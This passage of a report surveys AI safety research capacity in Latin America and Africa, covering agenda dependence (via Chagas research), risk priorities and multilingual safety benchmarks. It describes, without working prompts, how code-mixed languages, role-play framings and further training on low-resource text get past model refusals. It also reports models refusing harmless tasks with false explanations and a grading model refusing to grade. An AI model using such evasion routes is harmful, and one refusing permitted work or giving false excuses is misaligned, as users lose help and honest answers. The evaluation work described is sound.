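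The comparison with Chile is weakest on bargaining power. Observatories need dark, dry mountains, and few countries have them. Leighton reports that a telescope costs about $500,000 per night in Chile, compared with $725,000 in Hawaii and $830,000 in Spain, so Chile could ask for a lot before the savings disappeared. Data centres need cheap electricity, land and good connections, which many countries can offer. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Each of these companies can make countries compete to host its data centres.

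Chile has suffered from such competition even in astronomy. To outbid Spain for ESO's largest telescope, the government took a mountain from the Catholic University of the North, which ran a small observatory there. Argentina, Brazil and Chile could protect themselves by agreeing on a common minimum share for research, though they would still have to compete with every country outside the agreement. Brazil has the best chance of getting good terms alone because of its large domestic market.

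Another difference is that a Brazilian university can rent a GPU, whereas nobody in Chile could rent a night on an equivalent telescope. A reserved share of a data centre's computing power is therefore worth roughly what it would cost to rent. The share also gives researchers no right to examine the models that run there. A data centre outside São Paulo could serve a company's newest model to millions of people while local evaluators had no more access to it than any other paying customer.

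A government with some bargaining power would probably do better to ask for things that researchers cannot buy. It could ask an AI company to let a few local evaluators test models before release, or let them use versions without the usual filters under secure conditions. The company would be more likely to agree if it already trusted the country's evaluators, so the government should start training them long before it negotiates. Money for salaries would be a good second choice.

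### AI assistants and small teams

AI agents can now do much of the programming in a safety project. A linguist with an idea for a test no longer has to find a programmer to build it, and a team of two can attempt work that used to need five. The agents are cheap by research standards. The Bogotá organiser spent about $330 on AI tools for the whole hackathon.

AI coding assistants save less time overall than they save on programming, because somebody has to check the results. In a hypothetical example, an evaluation takes three weeks to plan, six to program and three to check. An assistant cuts the programming to one week, but checking now takes five because nobody on the team wrote the code. The project takes nine weeks instead of 12. A team with nobody able to check the code could finish in four weeks, but would risk publishing a mistake.

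AI assistants therefore help experienced researchers most, and Latin America has few such researchers in AI safety. A professor of computer security who has never had money for a research assistant could gain a great deal. A group of first-year students could produce far more reports without getting better at recognising which are wrong, and would then need more of their supervisors' time.

AI assistants could also take over the work beginners used to learn from. An AI agent can now do much of a BAISH workshop replication in an afternoon. Senior researchers in the hubs may see less reason to take on a junior who needs months of help, which would close one of the main routes into the field for people from Bogotá or Nairobi.

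Small teams may also fall further behind even though they can do more than before. The leading AI companies use the same assistants, as well as stronger models they have not released, and can afford to run thousands of them at once. A project that is hard mainly because it requires a lot of programming is now a bad choice for a small group, because a company could finish it in days.

Training programmes can adapt fairly easily. Students could reproduce one paper without help to learn where experiments go wrong. They could then review several AI-written replications in which the organiser has planted errors, such as a test question that also appears in the training data. This would train them in the checking that small teams now need most. Planting convincing errors takes expertise, so even this exercise requires an experienced researcher.

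## Who chooses the research questions

A safety group in Latin America could have a good supervisor, enough computing power and a three-year grant, and still spend the whole grant on questions chosen by somebody in another country. The Argentine sociologist Pablo Kreimer has studied this problem, agenda dependence, since the 1990s. One of his main examples is research on Chagas disease, a parasitic infection that mostly affects poor people in Latin America. The example supports his theory less well than he suggests, but it helps show what to look for in AI safety.

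### Three periods of scientific contact

Kreimer and Meyer, in *Equality in the Networks?*, divide the history of Latin American science into three periods. From the late nineteenth century, foreign scientists, mostly European, came to the region and taught the basics of their disciplines. By the second half of the twentieth century, the region had its own established researchers, and the best connected worked with leading laboratories abroad. To be accepted there, they had to negotiate their topics and methods with the leaders of their field. Large networks, mostly led by Europeans and North Americans, have since replaced many of these partnerships, and the Latin Americans who join them have almost no say over the subject. Kreimer (2010), in *La recherche en Argentine*, compares the terms to a take-it-or-leave-it contract.

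Basalla also described three stages, but his ended in independence. In Kreimer's account, scientists gain money and foreign colleagues over time but lose control over what they study.

The size of the networks probably explains some of this loss. Between 2002 and 2006 the European Union offered €1 million a year to a network of 50 researchers and €5 million to one of 500. A team of five from Córdoba would make up a tenth of the smaller network but only a hundredth of the larger one, where the leaders could easily replace the team.

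Network leaders have practical reasons to invite Latin American researchers. *Constructivist Paradoxes Part 2* (Kreimer, 2022) mentions access to southern skies and the Amazon, knowledge of sub-Antarctic fish, and experiments that are hard to do in Europe, such as some clinical trials and tests of genetically modified crops. European groups can also give their Latin American partners the data collection and technical work while keeping the analysis and theory.

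### How prestige keeps the themes in place

Foreign partners can choose a research theme without forcing it on anyone. Suppose a biologist in Buenos Aires works with a famous laboratory in Paris. She publishes in better journals, so her university promotes her and puts her on the committees that hire staff and award grants. There she sincerely favours the kind of work she knows to be good. Her influence in Buenos Aires makes her a more attractive partner for other foreign laboratories, but her partners in Paris still choose the theme.

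Kreimer uses the term "subordinate integration" for international research networks in which Latin American scientists contribute real skill and benefit from belonging, but groups in richer countries control the ideas and money. Much of the work is what the French sociologist Gérard Lemaine called "hyper-normal" science, which is technically demanding but follows a problem that somebody else has defined. Researchers without foreign partners sometimes work on local needs, but they often imitate the well-connected groups.

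The Argentine geologist Amílcar Herrera made this complaint in 1971, when he wrote that most research in Latin America had very little to do with the region's most pressing needs. Kreimer later developed a theory to explain how this could happen even when the scientists were excellent and nobody was giving them orders.

But Kreimer's theory is hard to disprove. If a biologist studies a fashionable topic, he can call her subordinate if she is well connected and an imitator if she is isolated, when she might just think the topic is important. Kreimer and Meyer concede that they can't easily tell how much freedom a researcher has within a network. A better test is to compare what a country's scientists study with what its people need.

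### Research on Chagas disease

The parasite that causes Chagas disease, *Trypanosoma cruzi*, spreads mainly through insects that live in the cracks of poorly built rural houses. It can also pass through blood transfusions and from a mother to her baby. Six to seven million people are infected. Most feel well for years, but about a third eventually develop serious damage to the heart or digestive system.

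Argentina and Brazil have funded research on Chagas disease since the 1950s. At first, much of the work was about killing the insects that spread it. In the 1970s, molecular biology raised hopes of a vaccine, and some of Argentina's most prestigious laboratories began studying the parasite that causes the disease, *T. cruzi*. Their work interested foreign biologists because the parasite is useful for studying general questions about cells and genes. Kreimer (2015), in *Co-producing Social Problems and Scientific Knowledge*, argues that the foreign partners were interested in the results but not in the local concerns behind them.

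Argentine research on Chagas disease was a scientific success, producing 830 papers in the main international index between 1995 and 2005. Half were about the parasite, 23% about patients, 22% about the insects and 4% about how the disease spreads through a population. Yet Kreimer and Meyer found that no new drug or vaccine had appeared since the 1970s. They conclude that the researchers gained money and recognition by working on other people's priorities, and that nobody in Argentina could use what the researchers learned.

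Some of the supporting evidence is weak. Kreimer and Meyer point out that the research groups are not in the areas where the disease is common, but a molecular biology laboratory would probably be in a large city whatever it studied. Latin Americans also had a bigger role in at least one network than the theory suggests. Thirteen of the 20 laboratories that set out to sequence the parasite's genome in 1994 were Latin American, nine of them Brazilian.

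### What people said they needed

Arza and Colonna (2021), in *Exploring the links between research demand and supply*, tried to measure the mismatch directly. In 2019 they interviewed eight experts from science, medicine, education, charities and government, as well as members of five research projects, and read material from organisations of people with the disease. They used software to sort the abstracts of 19,383 papers from around the world into 12 topics, based on which words tended to appear together. The table lists the three needs that came up most often and compares each with the research on it.

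| Need | Research in Argentina | Research worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| New ways to control the insects | A national speciality | Steady |
| Early diagnosis and less transmission at birth | Modest, growing slowly | Growing, especially in Spain and the United States |
| Social science to improve education and policy | Very little | Little, but growing |

The first need, insect control, is real. Some insects have become resistant to insecticides, and others have moved into towns. The government had tried to eliminate the insects by replacing adobe houses, but residents resented losing their homes and thought keeping the houses clean would have been enough. Argentine researchers work on insect control mostly without foreign partners, so in this area local science does serve a local need.

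The research is also less dependent on foreigners than Kreimer's account implies. About 70% of the papers with a Latin American author had only Latin American authors. Arza and Colonna recommend closer ties with foreign networks for diagnosis and transmission at birth, because a good test for newborns would work in Argentina wherever it was developed.

Other results fit Kreimer's theory well. Papers on insect control get fewer citations, so a scientist who wants recognition abroad has a reason to avoid the subject. Argentine groups that study the parasite's biology often work with foreign researchers but rarely with one another. The biggest gap is in social science, and no prestigious laboratory has much reason to fill it.

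The comparison has some weaknesses. The index Arza and Colonna used leaves out many Spanish-language journals, where one would expect to find Argentine social science. The topic closest to social science that their software found was world health, which is only a rough match. People's answers may also depend on what they think is possible. Hardly anyone mentioned new drugs or a vaccine, perhaps because they did not expect either soon.

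### Why there was no new drug

Kreimer and Meyer's most striking fact is the lack of a new drug for Chagas disease, but they also discuss a simpler explanation for it. People with the disease are poor, so drug companies saw no market. Of 1,393 new medicines approved between 1975 and 1999, only 15 were for tropical diseases or tuberculosis. If Argentine biologists had spent those years designing drugs, they would still have needed somebody to pay for clinical trials.

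Sleeping sickness, an African disease caused by related parasites, is a useful comparison because its patients are also poor. In 2003 a non-profit, the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi), began to develop medicines for both diseases. Sleeping sickness now has two new oral treatments, fexinidazole and acoziborole (DNDi, *@ASTMH 2026*, 2026). Donors could therefore overcome the lack of a market, though it was a serious obstacle.

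For Chagas disease, donors' money was not enough. Fexinidazole cured infected mice, but *Interventions for Neglected Diseases Caused by Kinetoplastid Parasites* reports that parasite numbers in patients fell sharply but did not stay low. Antifungal drugs had also looked promising in animals, but *Advances and challenges in the search for new treatments for Chagas disease* calls their results in patients disappointing. The same organisation tried the same drug against both diseases and succeeded with only one, which suggests that Chagas disease is harder to treat.

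The lack of a market probably best explains the years before 2003, and scientific difficulty explains much of what has happened since. The choice of research topics seems to have mattered less. It may even have helped, because one obstacle to new drugs is that scientists know of few reliable points at which to attack the parasite. Finding more requires the kind of basic biology that Kreimer and Meyer thought too remote from local needs.

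Treatment has improved a little since they wrote. They mention a single drug, benznidazole, used only in the first phase of the infection. Doctors also have nifurtimox, which is just as old, and both drugs can work early in the chronic phase. The usual course lasts 60 days and often has side effects. A trial with 450 adults in Bolivia, described in Europa Press' *Un estudio identifica una potencial terapia "más segura y práctica"* (2026), compared six ways of giving the two drugs:

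| | Benznidazole, 60 days | Benznidazole, 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Drug-related side effects | 60% | 37% |
| Finished without interruption | 60% | 83% |
| No detectable parasite after three years | 95% | 94% |

With only about 75 people per group, the trial could have missed a real difference of several percentage points in the last row, so the researchers want larger trials before doctors change the standard course. DNDi describes a planned trial that would compare two, four and eight weeks of benznidazole in 540 adults in Argentina and Bolivia. A new drug is further off. Williment (2026), in *Novartis*, reports that a single dose of a compound from the Swiss drug company Novartis cured chronic infection in mice, but other drugs that cured mice later failed in patients.

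A research institute in Barcelona helped lead the Bolivian trial, but patients have an interest in a shorter treatment, so research with a foreign partner can still serve local priorities.

Even a perfect drug would not help most patients, because fewer than 1% of infected people get a diagnosis and treatment, or fewer than 70,000 if seven million people have the infection. Research on how to reach the rest might save more lives than another study of the parasite, and it falls in the area where Arza and Colonna found the largest gap.

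### Does AI safety follow the same pattern?

AI safety groups in Latin America resemble Kreimer's well-connected scientists in some ways. BAISH's members, for example, learn the field from a foreign organisation's course and publish on topics popular in the hubs.

But safety researchers have little of the local prestige that completes Kreimer's circle. A young researcher with co-authors in Berkeley does not decide whom the University of Buenos Aires hires. As a result, safety researchers can't crowd out other subjects, but they also have fewer local resources to fall back on if their foreign partners lose interest.

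An imported topic may also do less harm in AI safety than in medicine. A method for detecting hidden goals in AI models would protect people in Córdoba as well as in California, and no local company would have to manufacture it. But it would protect them only if foreign AI companies chose to use it.

### Catastrophic risk and present harms

Critics such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the field's focus on catastrophic risk takes attention, money and legitimacy away from people whom AI systems already harm, for example through discrimination or surveillance. They also think the focus reflects the outlook of Silicon Valley, where companies and donors would rather discuss a future superintelligence than today's products. In Latin America, most public debate about AI concerns bias, lost jobs, surveillance and dependence on foreign technology,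 so a student who joins a safety group there may find that its priorities are quite different from her neighbours'.

The argument about donors is fairly convincing. Nearly all the known money for safety groups in the region comes from foreign philanthropists who worry about catastrophic risk, and this probably affects what the groups study.

The argument about displacement is weaker. It holds only if the same money would otherwise have gone to work on present harms, and these donors would probably have spent it on catastrophic risk somewhere else. The region's laws also show little sign of displacement. Peru's AI law and the bills under discussion in Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Colombia in mid-2026 were mainly about harms from systems already in use, and none had a rule on losing control of an AI system. All of them were modelled on the European Union's AI Act, so lawmakers who focus on present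 harms can evidently take their agenda from abroad too.

Alignment research more plausibly displaces other research by taking up people's time. A talented student who spends six months on alignment cannot spend those months studying how a welfare agency's software treats poor families. The region has so few experienced supervisors that even a handful of such choices could matter.

### Why countries that do not build AI might still care

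Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, reply to the view that poorer countries should leave advanced AI to others. Three of the five have worked at the ILINA Program, an African research group. They define highly capable AI as systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people, and describe six ways it could harm countries that have no part in building it:

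- **Lost income.** Companies in rich countries could automate work they now send abroad, such as telemarketing and IT services, and later manufacturing.
- **Worse wars.** Cheap autonomous weapons would let small groups carry out large attacks, and foreign governments could supply them, as some already supply drones.
- **Lasting dictatorships.** A government could watch its opponents constantly and rely less on police or soldiers who might refuse orders.
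- **Manipulation.** Surveys find more trust in AI in Brazil, India and South Africa than in rich countries.
- **Cultural loss.** Models trained mostly on Western text and judgments could spread Western values.
- **Mass death.** A powerful system that pursued the wrong goals could kill people everywhere, including in countries that had gained little from it.

The argument about income is the strongest, because it depends only on foreign companies doing what is cheapest for them. A country that sells inexpensive office work could lose its customers without using any AI itself. The argument about manipulation is more speculative, because trusting AI does not necessarily make people easy to deceive, and the supporting evidence about education comes from studies of misinformation in general.

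Abungu and colleagues doubt that such countries could protect themselves with domestic laws alone, because people can get around a ban with software that hides their location, and the data centres may be abroad. They also knew of no regulator in these countries that had investigated the use of AI. They therefore want governments to appoint experts on highly capable AI and to form coalitions that press AI companies and Western governments while the technology is still under development.

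This is a good reason for Kenya or Bolivia to have its own experts, but it does not determine what they should study. It also makes the dispute look smaller, because five of the six dangers are larger versions of problems the critics already worry about, or are closely related to them. The disagreement is mostly about the sixth, and about how much effort to devote to a danger that has not yet arrived.

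### Gradual disempowerment

Some people in Latin America hope to connect the two concerns through the idea of gradual disempowerment, which Jan Kulveit and colleagues set out in 2025. In their account, humans could lose control without any AI system seizing power. Governments and companies pay attention to people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of these roles, institutions would have less reason to do what people want, even if each step seemed sensible at the time.

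A tax office might start by using a model to flag suspicious returns. The model does well, so the office lets it decide the simple cases, and later most of the others. After ten years the experienced inspectors have retired, and nobody left can tell whether a decision is wrong. If a foreign company owns the model, the country has also lost control of its tax system to that company. Latin American writers on economic dependence have described similar losses for decades, so the idea sounds familiar in the region.

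The two worries differ, however. People who worry about dependence fear that foreigners will gain power at their expense, while Kulveit and colleagues fear that people everywhere will lose it. A Brazilian model on Brazilian computers would protect the tax office from the foreign company, but the inspectors would still forget how to do their jobs. Training inspectors to overrule the model would keep people involved, but the foreign company could still raise its prices or withdraw the service.

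A research project could examine both. It might record how many of an agency's decisions depend on a model, how often staff overrule it, whether they are right to do so, and how long the agency could operate if the supplier withdrew. Researchers in Bogotá or Nairobi could do this without access to an unreleased model, and they would know the agencies better than researchers in Berkeley would. They would not learn from it whether a future model might deceive its developers, so such projects would reduce the competition between the two agendas but not end it.

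### Signs of an independent agenda

To make international science more equal, Kreimer and Meyer suggest including people in the large networks who can speak for poorer countries' needs, strengthening regional networks, and coordinating from several places instead of one centre. Safety groups in Buenos Aires, Bogotá and Goiás could follow the suggestion about regional networks by proposing a project together, since a foreign partner could replace any one of them more easily than all three.

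Funders and researchers can use the four signs in this table, all at least partly observable, to check whether such changes work.

| Sign | What to check | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Local researchers lead papers | First and last authors, and where they work | They may lead work on an imported topic |
| Local researchers propose topics | Whether the idea existed before the funder's call | Applicants guess what funders like |
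| The group can refuse a grant | The largest funder's share, and how long salaries would last without it | A group with no employees can refuse at little cost |
| Local organisations use the results | Decisions that a ministry, hospital or court changed | Some alignment research has no local user but helps everyone |

All four are worth checking, because a field can do well on one and badly on another. Latin American researchers wrote most of their Chagas papers without foreign co-authors, but much of the work had no obvious local user. The African HIV researchers whose colleagues returned from the United States contributed to more papers but did not detectably lead more of them.

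The evidence from AI safety work in Latin America is also mixed. The Bogotá hackathon team that studied drone attacks by Colombian armed groups chose a clearly local topic, even though a foreign organisation ran the competition. Refusing money is much harder. BAISH depends so heavily on Coefficient Giving that refusing its money would be very costly. Refusals are rarely public, but a group could at least publish how many months it could continue without its largest donor.

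Asking applicants to explain why their project matters locally is unlikely to achieve much. Latin American science agencies did this for more than two decades. According to Kreimer and Meyer, scientists linked their existing projects to a broadly worded social problem, and nobody checked whether the results had been useful. A funder would learn more by waiting two years and then calling the ministry or hospital named in the application.

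Researchers could also repeat Arza and Colonna's comparison for AI safety. They would ask perhaps 30 people, including hospital managers, fraud investigators, teachers, officials and trade unionists, what they most need to know about the AI systems that affect their work. They would then sort the region's safety papers by topic and look for needs that nobody is studying, including how well models perform in local languages. People may not ask for research on dangers they have never heard of, so after the first answers the interviewers should describe a few possible risks, ask again, and record the new answers separately. One researcher could probably do this in three months, which would cost $9,000 at BAISH's budgeted salary for a senior post.

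## Testing AI models in local languages and settings

A small group in Goiânia or Lagos may be better placed than a company in San Francisco to study how safely AI models behave in local languages. The computing is cheap, and the work depends on people who know how their neighbours write. Researchers in Brazil and Colombia have already built tests for this.

### Why a model may refuse in English and comply in Yoruba

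Companies teach models to refuse harmful requests by training them on examples that are mostly in English. For this training to carry over to Yoruba, the model has to recognise a harmful request in Yoruba, and that recognition has to trigger a refusal.

Researchers disagree about why models fail to refuse harmful requests in some languages. *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, describes an earlier experiment with 14 languages in which the mechanism that produces refusals worked across languages, but models separated harmful requests from harmless ones less clearly outside English. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) argues instead that models represent the harm well enough but fail to act on it. A model that can't recognise harm in a language probably needs more examples in that language, whereas one that recognises harm but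 doesn't act on it may need only a small adjustment.

Mixing languages within a sentence, as many bilingual people do, can cause worse failures. In research that Banerjee and colleagues review, harmful requests succeeded about 9% of the time in English and 69% of the time in mixed-language versions. The rate passed 90% for some mixtures with Arabic or Hindi. The models' attention had moved from words such as "violence" to harmless parts of the sentence. Correcting this shift in attention recovered about 80% of the lost safety, which implies that roughly 21% of harmful requests still succeeded, more than twice the English rate.

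Fixes made in English may not work in other languages either. When researchers corrected a fact inside a model in English, the correction often did not carry over to Hindi, Tamil or Kannada.

### Failure rates in recent models

*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models in English and seven African languages, each with more than 10 million speakers. It counted an answer as off-target if it neither fulfilled nor refused a harmful request. In many of these cases, the model had apparently not understood the request.

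| Model | Harmful answers, English | Harmful answers, African languages | Off-target, English | Off-target, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 39.9% | 38.1% | 3.8% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4o | 16.5% | 23.5% | 4.5% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8% | 9.3% | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 17.9% | 11.6% | 3.4% | 10.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1% | 2.4% | 21.9% | 44.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9% | 32.6% | 5.0% | 24.0% |

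Excluding off-target answers, GPT-3.5 complied with 41% of harmful requests in English and 68% in African languages. It gave so many off-target answers that including them makes it look equally safe in both. OpenAI's later models understood African languages better and gave fewer harmful answers. The gap between English and African languages halved from 7 percentage points in GPT-4o to 3.5 in GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.2 still gave harmful answers 1.6 times as often in African languages as in English.

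Gemini 3.1 Pro gave harmful answers at almost the same rate in African languages as in English, and Grok 4.3 did better in African languages. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and relatively cheap model, failed more than twice as often in African languages as in English. This matters because developers with little money are likely to choose cheap models for their apps.

The comparison between companies is not entirely fair. Akinode and colleagues removed some prompts that GPT-5.2 easily refused, so the rest were unusually hard for that model. Gemini also gave off-target answers to 22% of the English requests, which it presumably understood, so such answers do not always indicate poor comprehension. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released newer models.

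### How to build a local test

A team first needs prompts. Translating an existing English set makes the results comparable with other studies, but leaves out harms that its writers never thought of. Akinode and colleagues used both adapted and new prompts. They adapted an English set, for example by changing a request for help with cheating in online exams into a question about how schools cheat in Uganda's national exams. Data collectors in Nigeria then wrote new prompts on subjects such as local government and regional conflict, without seeing the English set so that they would not imitate it.

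It helps to let people write as they normally would. *Going PLACES* (2026), which tested image generators, let participants mix languages. One Nigerian prompt used the Hausa word for animals in an English sentence. Participants do not have to be programmers. Nanton describes EDIA, a tool from the Argentine foundation Vía Libre that even secondary-school students can use to inspect models for bias.

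People need to check the translations. Akinode's team used machine translation, scored each result automatically and had two translators per language correct it. Google Translate did not reliably preserve Yoruba's accent marks, and commercial language models often refused to translate harmful text, so the team used an open model for Yoruba. The lead author also translated the localised prompts back into English to check them.

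The team then sends the same prompts to every model and records each model's exact version. Companies can withdraw a model before the team finishes its work, as happened with two versions of Grok during this project.

Most teams use another AI model to score the answers, since there are too many for people to read. The scoring model can also be poor at the local language. To check a scoring model, Akinode and colleagues had three native speakers label each of 1,500 answers, which would take 75 hours in total at one minute per label. The speakers and the model agreed less often in languages with less online text and in less widely supported scripts, where local tests are most useful.

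Scoring can also fail unnoticed. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) found in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* that their scoring model refused to grade two of the six safety questions in a Portuguese test, whatever the answer. Their project's earlier reports had therefore based the safety score on only four questions.

A good test also includes harmless requests, because a model that refused everything in Hausa would otherwise get a perfect score. *IndicJR* (2026), a test in South Asian languages, found models that refused harmless tasks, sometimes in English or with the false explanation that the user had supplied no text. Counting refusals also misses other problems. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) points out that a model can go along with a user's dangerous assumption even when the user hasn't requested anything it should refuse.

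Finally, the team should compare results for different groups of people. In this invented example, two models each receive 1,000 requests for insults, 800 about group A and 200 about group B.

| | Refused, group A | Refused, group B | Refused, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 720 of 800 (90%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) |
| Model 2 | 640 of 800 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) |

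Both models refuse 80% of the requests, but Model 1 gives much less protection to group B. With 500 requests about each group, Model 1's refusal rate would fall to 65% and Model 2's would stay at 80%.

### MiJaBench

The Federal University of Goiás built its test, MiJaBench, to find this kind of gap. *Safety Is Not Universal* (Brito, Rios and colleagues, 2026) describes the test's 43,961 requests for hateful text about 16 groups, 25,981 in English and 17,980 in Portuguese. Each request combines a hateful statement, a setting such as a festival or a scientific expedition, and one of four ways to get around a refusal, such as asking the model to play a character. Qwen-3-235B, a large Chinese model, wrote the requests. The hateful statements came from separate English and Portuguese collections because insults often lose their meaning in translation.

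The team sent every request to 14 models and collected 615,454 answers. Twelve of the models were open-weight, with roughly 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the other two were Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini. Three models scored the answers by majority vote, which matched human experts' judgements on 90.5% of a sample of 2,112.

A single model's refusal rate differed by up to 42% depending on the target. For example, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters refused 31% of the English requests about Black people but 8% of those about people with physical disabilities. The table shows, in percentage points, how far the refusal rate for each group covered in both languages was from the average.

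| Target group | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | +12.3 | +4.9 |
| LGBTQIA+ people | +6.5 | +3.1 |
| Muslims | +4.9 | +2.1 |
| Jews | +1.2 | +4.4 |
| Indigenous peoples | −2.1 | −1.1 |
| Women | −3.4 | +0.5 |
| Disabled people | −8.1 | −4.1 |

The gap between the results for Black people and disabled people was 20 points in English and 9 in Portuguese. Brito and colleagues suggest that safety training reflects American public debate, and that this debate influences models' behaviour less in Portuguese. The Brazilian team thus found a weakness in English safety training that tests usually miss because they report one figure for all hate speech.

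Part of the gap may come from the test, which uses different hateful statements for each group. If the statements about disabled people are milder or less familiar as insults, models would refuse fewer of them even when treating the groups alike. Using the same sentences for every group, with only the group's name changed, would show whether the wording contributes to the gap.

Brito and colleagues also tried a remedy, training a Llama model with one billion parameters to prefer refusals over its own harmful answers. They left out all examples about Native Americans, but the model's refusal rate for requests about that group still rose from 32% to 73%. This is promising, but MiJaBench has no harmless requests, so the model may have learned to refuse more requests of every kind. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which trains models for safety in many languages, deals with this problem by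 adding short harmless tasks to the training data and translating some of them.

### SESGO

*SESGO* (Robles, Bernal and colleagues, 2025) tested models for stereotypes in Spanish. Most of the team works in Bogotá, at the Universidad de los Andes and the company Quantil. About 60% of their 4,156 prompts are new, and the rest are adapted from an American test. Many build on popular sayings, such as "son pobres porque quieren" ("they're poor because they want to be").

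Each prompt tells a short story about people from two groups and asks a question about them. One story, based on a stereotype about laziness, involves a black player and a white player. If the story does not contain the answer, the model should choose "unknown". Another version of the story adds the missing fact. The prompts include both positive and negative questions, to check whether a model simply favours one group.

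Robles and colleagues combine accuracy with the direction of the errors:

bias score = √((1 − accuracy)² + (T − O)²)

T is the share of answers that are wrong in a way that harms the stereotyped group, and O is the share that harms the other group. A perfect model scores 0. The team adds a minus sign if the errors mostly harm the other group.

For stories without an answer that were available in both languages, a Llama 3.1 model with eight billion parameters was right 44.9% of the time in Spanish and 64.8% in English. In Spanish, T − O was 0.158, so its score was:

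√(0.551² + 0.158²) = 0.573

The English score was 0.369. About 64% of Llama's errors in Spanish harmed the stereotyped group, compared with 66% in English, so Robles and colleagues' figures do not quite support their conclusion that the model discriminates more strongly in Spanish when it makes mistakes. Llama guessed more often in Spanish, but its guesses were about equally biased in both languages. The result is still worse for people using Spanish, because 35% of all Llama's answers in Spanish harmed the stereotyped group, compared with 23% in English.

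The other models were not consistently worse in Spanish. Three of the six had higher bias scores in Spanish when the story lacked an answer, but all six did worse in English when the story contained one.

The results on migrants are stronger evidence for local tests. When the story lacked an answer, GPT-4o mini scored 0.006 on gender, 0.050 on race, 0.069 on class and 0.514 on migrants. All six models had their largest scores on migrants, though DeepSeek's errors mostly harmed the other group. The team based these prompts on 35 recurring messages about migrants that a Latin American monitoring project had found on social media. The American test had no suitable equivalent, so a translation of it would not have revealed the problem. Differences in how the team wrote the prompts may explain part of the result.

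### Choosing among Africa's languages

Africa has more than 2,000 languages, so researchers there have to decide which to test first. In the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, published in October 2026, Azime, Alabi and colleagues rank languages for inclusion in future safety tests. They compared how much online text each language has, how well models perform in it, how many people speak it, and whether a country where people speak it has a national AI policy. They also sent a questionnaire to native speakers and local technologists.

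Fifteen languages, including Hausa, Swahili, Amharic, Yoruba and Zulu, are in the top category, "fully ready". Another ten are "mostly ready" and 33 are "emerging". All the others need basic work first, usually because no standard test covers them. African languages make up less than 0.5% of the documents in one large collection of non-English web text. On a set of ordinary tasks, GPT-4.1 averaged 67 across 14 African languages, compared with 81 in English.

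"Ready" here means that researchers could build a useful safety test, not that models are safe in the language. Six of TukaBench's seven languages are in the top category, and isiXhosa is in the next. Starting with these languages is practical because it is hard to tell whether a model is unsafe in a language it can barely process. But speakers of Wolof or Fon, for whom current models work worst, will then wait longest for safety tests. The policy criterion seems less useful, since a government can publish an AI strategy without paying any translators.

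### Latam-GPT

Chile's national AI centre launched Latam-GPT on 10 February 2026 to counter American bias in AI, according to Buenos Aires Times' *Latam-GPT* (2026). The project's page, *LATAM GPT*, calls it the first foundation model created completely within Latin America. However, *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026), which tested the model's knowledge of regional culture, describes it as Meta's Llama 3.1 further trained on 300 billion tokens of Spanish, Portuguese and English.

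If so, Latam-GPT may be less safe than Meta's own version. *Minionese* cites research in which further training on harmless text in a low-resource language was enough to undo a model's safeguards. The risk may be smaller in Spanish and Portuguese, but researchers need to measure it.

The June 2026 regional survey found no systematic safety evaluation of Latam-GPT, and none seems to have appeared since. In October, TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026) reported that Microsoft would give the project $250,000 in cloud computing credits and that the partners planned case studies in education, health and public services. An evaluation should come before any of these uses. Running one on four GPUs for a week, at $3 an hour per GPU, would cost about $2,000, less than 1% of the credits.

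Other Portuguese-language projects have published safety results. *AMALIA Technical Report* (2026) reports that the last stage of training more than halved the rate of successful attacks on a model for European Portuguese. Menezes and colleagues published their code and data for a much smaller Brazilian model.

Latin American researchers could also start testing Latam-GPT with SESGO, the Portuguese half of MiJaBench, and AlphaNeural's *LatAm-RT*, a set of 284 prompts in Latin American Spanish with three levels of local detail. *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* (2026) proposes a website, LatamBoard, where regional teams could publish tests and compare models, including Latam-GPT.

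### Should the region specialise in local testing?

The regional survey, written by a Brazilian, argues that local testing may be the most important safety work Latin America can do, because few people elsewhere could do it well. Developers do seem to lack the necessary knowledge. An engineer in California, for example, is unlikely to know what Peruvians say about Venezuelan migrants, and none of the 22 practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) had worked with experts outside computer science on such tests.

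Developers can also use the results to train their models. A test like MiJaBench gives them examples of failures as well as a score, and the Goiás experiment suggests that training on these examples can help groups the examples leave out. Building such a test could give a small team more influence on a model's behaviour than most other projects could.

But specialising could confine researchers to local topics while people in the hubs choose the general questions, which is a form of agenda dependence. TukaBench, which needed local knowledge but not an African laboratory, shows how this might happen. Researchers in Montreal and at Microsoft wrote the paper, while people in Nigeria wrote many of the prompts and native speakers translated them.

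Developers may also train their models on these tests. If a company does this with MiJaBench, people in Brazil may be safer, but the team in Goiás will need a new test. The company might not need the team, since an AI model wrote all of MiJaBench's requests. SESGO's prompts about migrants would be harder to replace, because its team had to find out what people in the region say.

The gap between languages could also close, since Gemini 3.1 Pro's results show that a company can almost eliminate it in at least some African languages. But Claude Haiku 4.5's results show that not every model benefits, and equal refusal rates would not remove stereotypes about migrants. A team that only translates English prompts will probably run out of useful work before one that studies local harms.

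In Asia, Singapore organised a joint test with nine partner institutes, in which participants checked four models for cultural bias in English and regional languages (IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary*). A similar group in Latin America could ask AI companies for access or money in return for new tests.

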